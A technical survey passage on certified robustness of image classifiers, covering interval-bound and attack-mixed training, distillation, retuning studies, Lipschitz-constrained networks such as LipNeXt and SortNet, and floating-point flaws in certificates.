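The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2. The final training radius may exceed the test radius, which can make the network more robust on new images. Shi and colleagues later shortened the schedule by initializing the network's weights to keep the intervals from exploding. De Palma's CIFAR-10 runs last 160 or 260 passes through the data, and the radius grows during 80 of them.

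Gowal and colleagues used this recipe to certify 50.02% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 70.16%, and 32.04% at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 49.49%. They computed these certificates with a mixed-integer solver limited to ten minutes per image. At 2/255 the solver certified almost six points more than intervals alone. At 8/255 it added less than half a point to the 31.56% that intervals alone certified, because the network had adapted so well to the bounds.

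A network trained with interval bounds on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, reached a certified accuracy of 6.13% against changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel value. A classifier that always gives the same answer would reach 0.1%. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for the same network after ordinary training.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports, after checking with Gowal's team, that the CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 required an adversarial training loss in addition to interval bounds. Without that loss, certified accuracy was 26.48% instead of 31.56%.

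### The paradox of loose bounds

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden neurons and a single backward CROWN calculation for the output. It trains on a mixture of two lower bounds on the margin:

β × (CROWN bound) + (1 − β) × (interval bound)

CROWN-IBP trains on a weighted average of interval and CROWN lower bounds, which is valid because both bounds are valid. It reduced both clean and certified error compared with interval training. In the usual schedule, the weight on the CROWN bound, β, falls from 1 to 0 as the perturbation radius grows, so training ends on plain interval bounds even if CROWN's are tighter.

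In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bounds used to train it. They measured the bounds' tightness on an ordinary digit network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. DeepZ encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. hBox keeps linear formulas for stable neurons and uses intervals for undecided ones. The CROWN-IBP row shows training without the final switch to intervals.

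| Bounds | Tightness | Loss without jumps | Low sensitivity | Certified, digits at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

Intervals won in five of the six combinations of network and data they tried. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP was 0.7 points ahead.

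For any fixed network, the tighter hBox bounds certify every image that interval bounds certify, so the best network for hBox is at least as good as the best one for intervals. The difficulty must therefore be in finding that network by gradient descent, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons for it.

Some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a parameter that training adjusts. For w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1, and interval bounds give the same value. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line, usually setting its slope to 0 or 1 depending on which limit of the ReLU's input is larger in absolute value. As w rises past 0, the slope switches from 0 to 1 and the bound drops from 1 to almost 0, a change that the gradient before the jump does not reflect.

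The other reason is sensitivity. If the first-layer weights all shift by δ times a fixed vector, interval bounds remain piecewise linear in δ. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope of the upper line is u/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper limits of the ReLU's input, so the bounds become ratios of polynomials in δ. Their degree can multiply with each layer and can reach 60,000 for three layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

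A controlled experiment supports the first explanation. Jovanović and colleagues widened the intervals by a fixed amount before each ReLU, and the digit network's certified accuracy fell to 80.0%. They then varied the widening without ever exceeding that amount, which made the bounds tighter but introduced jumps. Certified accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with very many. Removing the jumps usually made the bounds looser or more sensitive, and none of the repaired versions outperformed intervals.

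Gaussian loss smoothing, which De Palma cites as an attempt to overcome these difficulties, averages the loss over random shifts of the weights. In the example above, the averaged bound declines gradually around w = 0, so gradient descent can follow it.

Theory also gives some reason to keep trying tighter bounds. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. However, the theorem does not guarantee that such a network is small or that training will find it. De Palma points to more recent results that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more. Both findings can hold because a function that can be approximated under either kind of bound may still need a much more awkward network under intervals.

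### Mixing bounds with attacks

The training loss does not have to be a valid bound on the worst-case loss, because a separate verifier certifies the network after training. Since about 2020, the most successful methods have therefore trained on a value between the attack loss, which underestimates the worst-case loss, and the interval loss, which overestimates it.

SABR, which *Certified Training* (2022) introduced, computes intervals over a small box inside the norm ball. If the box has radius τ, its loss is

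L_SABR = max L_IBP(x′, τ), over all x′ within ε − τ of x

where L_IBP(x′, τ) is the interval loss for the ball of radius τ around x′. An attack finds an approximate maximum, and the limit ε − τ keeps the box inside the original ball. As *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) explains, a smaller box accumulates less error on its way through the network, so training constrains the weights less and clean accuracy rises.

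In the example network, the worst point in the ball of radius 1 is (1, −1), with a margin of 0.1. For τ = 0.2, the centre of the box must lie within 0.8 of the original point, so it moves to (1, −0.8). Interval bounds over this small box give a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, compared with −0.4 over the whole ball. The small-box bound may not hold for the whole ball, because the attack may have missed a worse region.

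In the SABR paper's tests on the full CIFAR-10 test set, a network trained with the method had a clean accuracy of 79.52% and a certified accuracy of 62.57% at 2/255. Its accuracy under attack was 65.76%, so about 3% of images withstood the attack but were not certified. Training took about seven hours on one graphics card.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) obtains a similar effect by averaging. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

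L_MTL = (1 − α) × (loss at the attacked image) + α × (interval loss)

CC-IBP averages the margins first and then takes the loss:

L_CC = loss of [(1 − α) × (margins at the attacked image) + α × (interval bounds on the margins)]

CC-IBP and MTL-IBP both reduce to adversarial training at α = 0 and to interval training at α = 1. As α increases between these values, their losses rise continuously from the adversarial loss to the interval loss. The SABR loss does the same as its box grows from a point to the whole ball. In the example, α = 0.5 gives an average margin of −0.15 and a CC-IBP loss of 0.771, while the MTL-IBP loss is 0.779. Because cross-entropy is convex, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss for the same α.

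Interval bounds need little weight in training when the radius is small. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, De Palma's CC-IBP networks are trained with a weight of α = 0.01 on the bounds, and they certify more than 63% of the test images. Radius 8/255 requires a much larger weight, α = 0.5, which is consistent with the much lower clean accuracy at that radius.

### Learning from an uncertifiable teacher

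The adversarially trained networks in the first table classify clean images better than the certifiable ones. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, is designed to transfer some of this ability to certifiable networks through knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN-7, and the student imitates the teacher's features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer.

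CC-Dist aims to keep the student's features close to the teacher's clean features for every image in the ball. To do this, it adds a term to the training loss that approximates the largest squared distance between them. For each feature, it mixes the student's value at an attacked image with the feature's interval bounds, using the same α as CC-IBP. It then squares the distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the resulting range. If that range is 0 to 2 and the teacher's value is 0.5, the feature contributes (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25. The sum over all features is added to the CC-IBP loss with a small weight.

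The table shows averages over six training runs. ImageNet64 is the reduced ImageNet described above.

| Benchmark | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

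Clean accuracy rose on every benchmark. Certified accuracy rose on three, but at 8/255 the difference was within the variation between runs. The teacher has to be robust, since students of ordinarily trained teachers did worse. A more accurate teacher with a different architecture did not help either, although De Palma had trained it for fewer epochs.

A CC-Dist network's clean accuracy on ImageNet64 was 5.4 points higher than in the best earlier published result. De Palma gained 3.2 of those points, more than half, with the existing CC-IBP method alone, after finding that a much smaller α than in earlier work suited the benchmark.

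AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, keeps the interval loss of MTL-IBP but replaces the correct label in the attack loss with the teacher's class probabilities for the clean image. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the margin between class scores grows, so training keeps increasing the margin. If the teacher instead gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the target is a finite margin of log 9, or about 2.2. AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet, slightly higher than CC-Dist each time, but with lower clean accuracy.

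When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, its certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255 was 59.80%, almost five percentage points lower than De Palma had reported. The most important shared settings were the same. Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference, but concede that more tuning might narrow the gap. This gap is several times larger than the lead researchers usually report when they claim a new method is the best.

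### Retuning the older methods

Certified training methods have many settings, including the learning rate, the schedule, the training radius and the weights κ, α or β. Changing these can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, yet most papers report a single network per benchmark. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) instead compares whole trade-off curves, or Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network at least matches it on one accuracy and beats it on the other.

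For each method and benchmark, three automatic searches tuned all settings together, with 100 training runs per search. During the search, fast incomplete verifiers estimated certified accuracy. α,β-CROWN then checked networks from the resulting Pareto front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares published results with those of networks from the new fronts.

| Benchmark | Method | Published: clean / certified | Retuned: clean / certified |
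|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% |
| | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.95% / 63.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 55.11% / 33.77% |
| | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 55.29% / 34.49% |
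| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
| | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 39.80% / 30.45% |

Retuning helped the two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, most on CIFAR-10, and SABR most on TinyImageNet. One change that turned out to matter for both older methods was that later researchers had dropped Gowal's gradual shift from clean loss to interval loss. SABR and MTL-IBP remain clearly ahead of IBP and CROWN-IBP at the small radii. SABR is better when clean accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP is better when certified accuracy does.

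At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the methods have similar trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, and each contributes to the combined Pareto front. Plain IBP and CROWN-IBP even give the best certified accuracy at the high end of clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images and then report accuracy on those same images. This favours settings that happen to suit those images, so the reported accuracy is likely to overestimate accuracy on new ones. De Palma also did this to keep his comparison with earlier work fair.

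Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test set in their main comparison, so the retuned figures above have the same flaw. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. At 2/255 every resulting curve was strictly worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost all were. Setting images aside also leaves fewer for training, which may explain part of the gap. Tuning on the test set makes it uncertain what share of new images would receive a certificate, but each individual certificate remains valid because it is a proof about a particular image and network.

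Results also vary with the random seed. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with three seeds, the standard deviation was as high as half a percentage point, and some networks from the fronts turned out to have done well by chance. They therefore treat only differences above half a point as real.

By this standard, most of the ranking at 2/255 disappears. De Palma claimed a new state of the art for CC-Dist there, but retuned SABR has 0.4 points more clean accuracy and 0.3 points less certified accuracy, which is effectively a tie. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is also only about half a point higher than that of the best retuned MTL-IBP network, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower. On TinyImageNet, retuned SABR is ahead of AD-CERT on both measures, and MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 30.67%. CC-Dist still has the highest clean accuracy. The search did not include CC-Dist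 or AD-CERT, which might also improve with the same tuning.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has stagnated, rising only from 34.97% for IBP in 2021 to 35.84% for AD-CERT in 2026. This conclusion does not depend on which method is slightly ahead. SortNet, a network built so that it cannot amplify ℓ∞ changes, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at this radius, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%.

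## Image classifiers built with a known Lipschitz constant

SortNet certifies predictions without interval bounds or branch and bound. It belongs to a family of networks whose layers limit how fast the outputs can change, so a single run gives both a prediction and a certificate. The limit is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can amplify a change in its input. If the constant is 1, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1. Most networks of this kind certify robustness to ℓ2 changes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach up to 2 billion parameters.

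### From margin to radius

Suppose F maps an image to its class scores and has Lipschitz constant L under the ℓ2 norm. For any two images x and x′,

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖

At x the network predicts class y with margin m. A change of length δ moves the whole list of scores by at most Lδ. An attacker who wants class j to win gets the most out of this movement by lowering y's score and raising j's by the same amount. Each score then moves by Lδ/√2, because the squares of the two movements must add up to (Lδ)², and the gap between the scores shrinks by √2 × Lδ. The gap was at least m, so class y keeps winning as long as √2 × Lδ is smaller than m:

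certified radius = m / (√2 × L)

With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 is just enough to certify an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Under the ℓ∞ norm, y's score can fall by the full Lδ while j's rises by the same amount, so the radius is m/(2L). For a network that outputs the margin itself as a single number, like the example network in the previous sections, the radius is m/L.

### Why the product of layer constants is usually loose

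Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Chiron and colleagues note, but an upper bound for a chain of layers is easy to get by multiplying the layers' constants. Under ℓ2, a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

In the example network, the first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which stretches every vector by a factor of √2. The output layer subtracts one neuron from the other and also has a Lipschitz constant of √2. The product is 2, so the certificate at (0.5, 0) covers a radius of 2.1/2 = 1.05. The nearest point where the margin reaches zero is (1.05, −1.05), about 1.185 away. The product equals the network's true Lipschitz constant, since the margin falls at a rate of 2 when x2 decreases while both neurons are active. The certified radius is still smaller than the true distance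 because the margin does not fall that fast all the way to the boundary.

Under ℓ∞ the product itself is too large. Each layer has a constant of 2, the largest sum of absolute weights in a row, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is 0.525, half the true radius of 1.05. The product allows for both hidden neurons moving by 2δ at once, which is impossible because x1 + x2 moves that far only if the inputs move in the same direction, and x1 − x2 only if they move in opposite directions. The network's actual constant is 2, which would certify the true radius.

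These mismatches multiply with depth. If one layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together leave every input unchanged. Their combined Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, but the product of the layers' constants is 9. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, measured how loose the product is for ordinary networks under ℓ∞. For a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the product averaged 365 million, while linear bounds that hold only near a given image gave 1.05 million. For a six-layer TinyImageNet network, the figures were 87 million and about 25,000.

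Even a Lipschitz estimate of 1.05 million is too large to be useful for certification, since a margin of 10 would give a radius of about 0.000005. Better estimates alone would not give ordinary networks useful certificates, because many of them really are very steep. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a standard 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image and found that it dropped from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

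Orthogonal matrices remove the mismatch between layers because they rotate or mirror their input without changing its length. Each layer stretches every direction by a factor of exactly 1, so multiplying the layers' factors gives the exact stretch of the layers combined. With ReLU between the layers, this would no longer hold, because ReLU shortens vectors by setting negative numbers to zero. Many designs therefore use MaxMin, which takes numbers in pairs and outputs the larger one followed by the smaller one. This only reorders the numbers, so the vector keeps its length.

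### Penalties, parameterizations and rotations

Brau and colleagues sort methods for keeping layers 1-Lipschitz by whether they impose the constraint in the loss, the network or the optimiser.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. With suitable step sizes, each gradient step on it replaces every singular value s of W, the stretch along one of its main directions, with s(3 − s²)/2. A stretch of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Limited computation allows only a few such steps after each ordinary weight update, so the matrix ends up close to orthogonal, and a certificate still requires a bound on its true norm. LiResNet, a later design, also adds a penalty to the loss. It estimates each block's Lipschitz constant during training and penalises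 the product of these estimates.

A parameterization instead passes a matrix θ through a formula whose output is always 1-Lipschitz, so gradient descent can update θ without constraints. The table gives the formulas for fully connected layers, where A = θ − θᵀ.

| Method | Layer | Main cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | a matrix inverse |
| SOC | exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + … | cutting off the series leaves an error |
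| AOL | θD^(−1/2), where D holds the row sums of the absolute entries of θᵀθ | the layer can shrink some directions |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | the activation is part of the layer |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | one layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix |

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the BRO formula, which is a mirror reflection. If θ is the single column (1, 1), the reflection maps the point (a, b) to (−b, −a). Adding columns to θ makes the reflection flip more directions at once. A square θ would flip all of them, and the layer would always be −I, so θ must have fewer columns than rows.

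Making each small filter orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Cayley and BRO layers therefore apply a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. If all of these matrices are orthogonal, so is the convolution. This method requires a Fourier transform and its inverse at every layer, as well as arithmetic with complex numbers.

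Approximation errors matter more here than in ordinary training, because a layer that stretches vectors even slightly invalidates the certificates. Lai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that SOC's truncated series can produce layers that are not 1-Lipschitz. They also found that LOT, another orthogonal layer, loses orthogonality for some starting weights even in 64-bit arithmetic. BRO avoids the problem by using a closed formula.

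### How LipNeXt is built

LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal through the optimiser. An ordinary gradient step adds a matrix to the weights, which destroys orthogonality. LipNeXt multiplies them by a rotation instead:

X ← X × exp(Δ)

Here Δ is the step that the optimiser computes from the gradient, restricted to matrices with Δᵀ = −Δ. In two dimensions, such a matrix has the entries 0, −t, t and 0, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the weight matrix stays orthogonal after every update.

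Matrix exponentials are slow to compute, but large networks train with small steps, so LipNeXt approximates the exponential with the first few terms of its power series. It uses I + Δ + Δ²/2 for the smallest steps and adds one or two more terms for larger ones. With the three-term version, a rotation by 0.03 radians lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million, and 100,000 such steps would lengthen them by about 1%. The optimiser therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data. At regular intervals, it also returns to an earlier set of weights and applies only half of the rotation accumulated since. On CIFAR-10, leaving out either correction lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 by just under one percentage point.

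No comparable update is known for convolution filters, so LipNeXt does without them. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel that wraps around the edges preserves length only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Averaging neighbouring pixels, for instance, turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. A filter with one such entry just shifts the image, possibly with its sign reversed. Each LipNeXt block therefore works as follows:

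1. It adds a learned number to each pixel position, which lets later steps tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ. The remaining three quarters stay in place.
3. It multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix M and adds a constant to each channel.
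4. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

R lets each block shift a different mixture of channels. The shifts combine neighbouring pixels in place of filters, and without them certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all channels also lowered it, to 67.4%, perhaps because information about where features were is then lost. The absolute value keeps lengths unchanged, as MaxMin does, and can replace MaxMin exactly after a rotation by 45 degrees, because the larger of a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2.

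### Losses that widen the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can have valid but useless certificates if its margins are close to zero. Fixing L at 1 is only a convention, since dividing all scores by 10 divides both the margin and the constant by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged. Whether training produces margins that are large relative to L depends on the loss. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss on adjusted scores:

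(F(x) − offset × e_y) / temperature

where e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The offset handicaps the correct class, which must therefore win by more. An offset of √2 × Lε asks for the margin that a certificate at radius ε requires. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but costs more clean accuracy.

GloRo, another loss, adds an extra class for "not certified". This class's score is the highest score among the classes other than the predicted one, plus √2 × Lε, so it is lower than the predicted class's score exactly when the prediction is certified at radius ε. EMMA, the loss LipNeXt uses, adapts the required margin to each image and concentrates on the other class whose score is close to the correct class's.

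Lai and colleagues argue that losses that encourage large margins have to limit how much margin they seek on each image. They derive from the limited complexity of Lipschitz networks that these networks cannot achieve wide margins on every training image. An earlier loss rewarded larger margins without limit, which uses capacity on images that already have a certificate. The logit annealing loss of BRONet, their network built from BRO layers, reduces the reward as the margin grows, so that more of the remaining images can be certified.

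### LipNeXt's results

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier designs on CIFAR-10. All columns except the clean one give certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
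| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| *With generated images:* | | | | | |
| Cayley | 68 million | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| BRO | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
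| LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt is more accurate on clean images and at the smallest radius but less accurate at the other two radii. AOL and SLL certify more images at 108/255, but their clean accuracy is much lower. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline in the larger network to overfitting on a small dataset. They added images generated by a diffusion model to the training set, which helped every method. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points.

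The lower rows also suggest that the choice of orthogonal layer matters little. With generated images, Cayley layers are within a point of BRO layers at every radius. The original Cayley network scores at least nine points lower than BRONet, but most of that gap probably came from differences in architecture, loss and size.

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius:

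| Network | Parameters | 36/255: clean / certified | Radius 1: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

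At radius 1, LipNeXt has more than twice LiResNet's clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy is eight percentage points higher. At radius 36/255, its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with generated images, and it has more than twenty times as many parameters, though LipNeXt was trained without generated images in this comparison. On a subset of 400 classes, quadrupling the network's width, which multiplies the parameter count by about sixteen, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, or a little under two points per doubling of the parameter count. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 blocks brought no improvement.

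The 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. One pass through ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt can use the 16-bit number format bfloat16. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in that format, and BRONet's Fourier transforms require more precise complex numbers.

### When the constant is wrong

A certificate divides by the Lipschitz constant L, so underestimating L makes every certified radius too large. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the original GloRo program while building a formally verified certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded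 within that distance on most of them. Gram iteration avoids underestimating the norm because it approaches the true value from above.

Rounding in the network itself is a separate problem. It can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are, so no Lipschitz constant can bound the change. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether Lipschitz certificates have enough slack to cover these jumps. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii below about 0.000002, and none for real test images at standard radii.

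Murray then altered a digit classifier by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in floating-point arithmetic, rounding the large numbers removes the small digits that carry the signal. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. A search found counterexamples for 24 of them. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, counterexamples refuted 7.9% of the certificates. To fix this, he bounds the rounding error over the whole ball and requires that much extra margin, which eliminated few certificates on most of his networks.

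His program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Brau and colleagues warn that training LipNeXt in low precision makes its Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If each of the 96 orthogonal matrices in a 32-block LipNeXt stretched vectors by 0.1%, the constant could be as high as 1.10 and the certified radii about a tenth too large.

### Networks for ℓ∞ changes

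ℓ2 certificates are of little use against changes to every pixel, because an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows changes about four times as long as the largest ℓ2 radius reported above for that dataset. A network for this case has to be 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ itself.

The ℓ∞-distance network replaces the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance:

u(x) = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

Each neuron in an L-infinity distance net computes the largest difference between its inputs and its weights. If no input moves by more than δ, this difference cannot move by more than δ, so the network is 1-Lipschitz for any weights. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a two-layer net can certify a whole training set perfectly at radius r if images of different classes are more than 2r apart. The construction has one hidden neuron per training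 image and acts as a nearest-neighbour classifier. CIFAR-10 meets the condition with r = 0.106, well above 8/255 (0.031). The theorem covers only training images, which the network has memorised, and gives no guarantee for new ones.

ℓ∞-distance networks are hard to train because the maximum passes a gradient to only one input. Training therefore starts with a smoother distance, the ℓp norm with p = 8, and raises p to about 1,000. In a six-layer network with 5,120 neurons per layer, p = 8 allows a Lipschitz constant of about 600, so margins early in training are a poor guide to those of the final network. An earlier method compensated by setting a target margin so large that only 1.62% of training images reached it. Zhang and colleagues instead began with cross-entropy and moved gradually to a loss on the certified margin as p grew. Certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06% with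 the same architecture.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains why weighted sums do so badly under ℓ∞. A weighted sum is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ only if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. If the sum is used to detect whether any of d inputs is 1 instead of 0, at least one input must have a weight of at most 1/d in absolute value. Switching on that input alone changes the sum by at most 1/d, whereas it changes the maximum by 1. For a class of such logical functions, the paper proves that networks of weighted sums and ordinary activations, of any size, cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d), although a radius of 1/2 is possible.

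SortNet generalises the distance neuron. It sorts the values |xᵢ + bᵢ| from largest to smallest and adds them with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. With ρ = 0, the output is just the maximum, as in a distance neuron. With ρ = 0.5, the values 3, 2 and 1 give 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 2.125. Sorting is slow, so during training SortNet drops each value at random with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest, which gives the same result on average.

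SortNet has an advantage only at large radii. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, its best version certifies 56.94% of images, while networks trained with both interval bounds and attacks certify more than 64%. At 1/255, it certifies 18.18% on TinyImageNet and 9.54% on ImageNet64, compared with about 30% and 14% for the interval methods.

### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

A Lipschitz constraint does not by itself rule out good classifiers, although a common objection is that it leaves a network too weak to classify well. With two classes, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a 1-Lipschitz score, and it certifies exactly the true radius. The objection has more force against particular architectures, which may be unable to represent that score.

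The function |x| shows the difficulty with ReLU networks. A two-layer network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each layer then has an ℓ2 constant of √2, so their product is 2, although |x| has a constant of 1. Scaling the layers down to a product of 1 gives only |x|/2. Adding the layer's input back to its output solves this. With θ = −1 and b = 0, an SLL layer computes x + 2 × ReLU(−x), which equals |x|.

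Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with such shortcuts can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. Anil and colleagues proved the same for networks that sort groups of neurons, but their proof is for ℓ∞ and does not carry over directly to ℓ2. Zhang and colleagues showed that under ℓ∞, networks that sort neurons only in pairs, as MaxMin does, need depth proportional to the number of inputs to represent every logical function. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, a shallow MaxMin network certified 2.0% of handwritten digits, while SortNet certified 93.40%.

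The approximation theorems for 1-Lipschitz functions cover networks with a single output, and whether they extend to networks with several class scores is an open question. They also don't establish how large a network must be or whether training will find it. LipNeXt's 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is better evidence that accurate classifiers can satisfy the constraint, at least with enough data. On ImageNet, training for wide margins still lowers clean accuracy, from 57.0% to 41.0% between the two radii.

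### Attention has no finite constant

LipNeXt has the general layout of a transformer but no attention, the operation through which the parts of an input, called tokens, exchange information. Attention computes a weighted average of all tokens for each token, using weights that depend on products of the tokens. The input therefore affects both the weights and the values being averaged.

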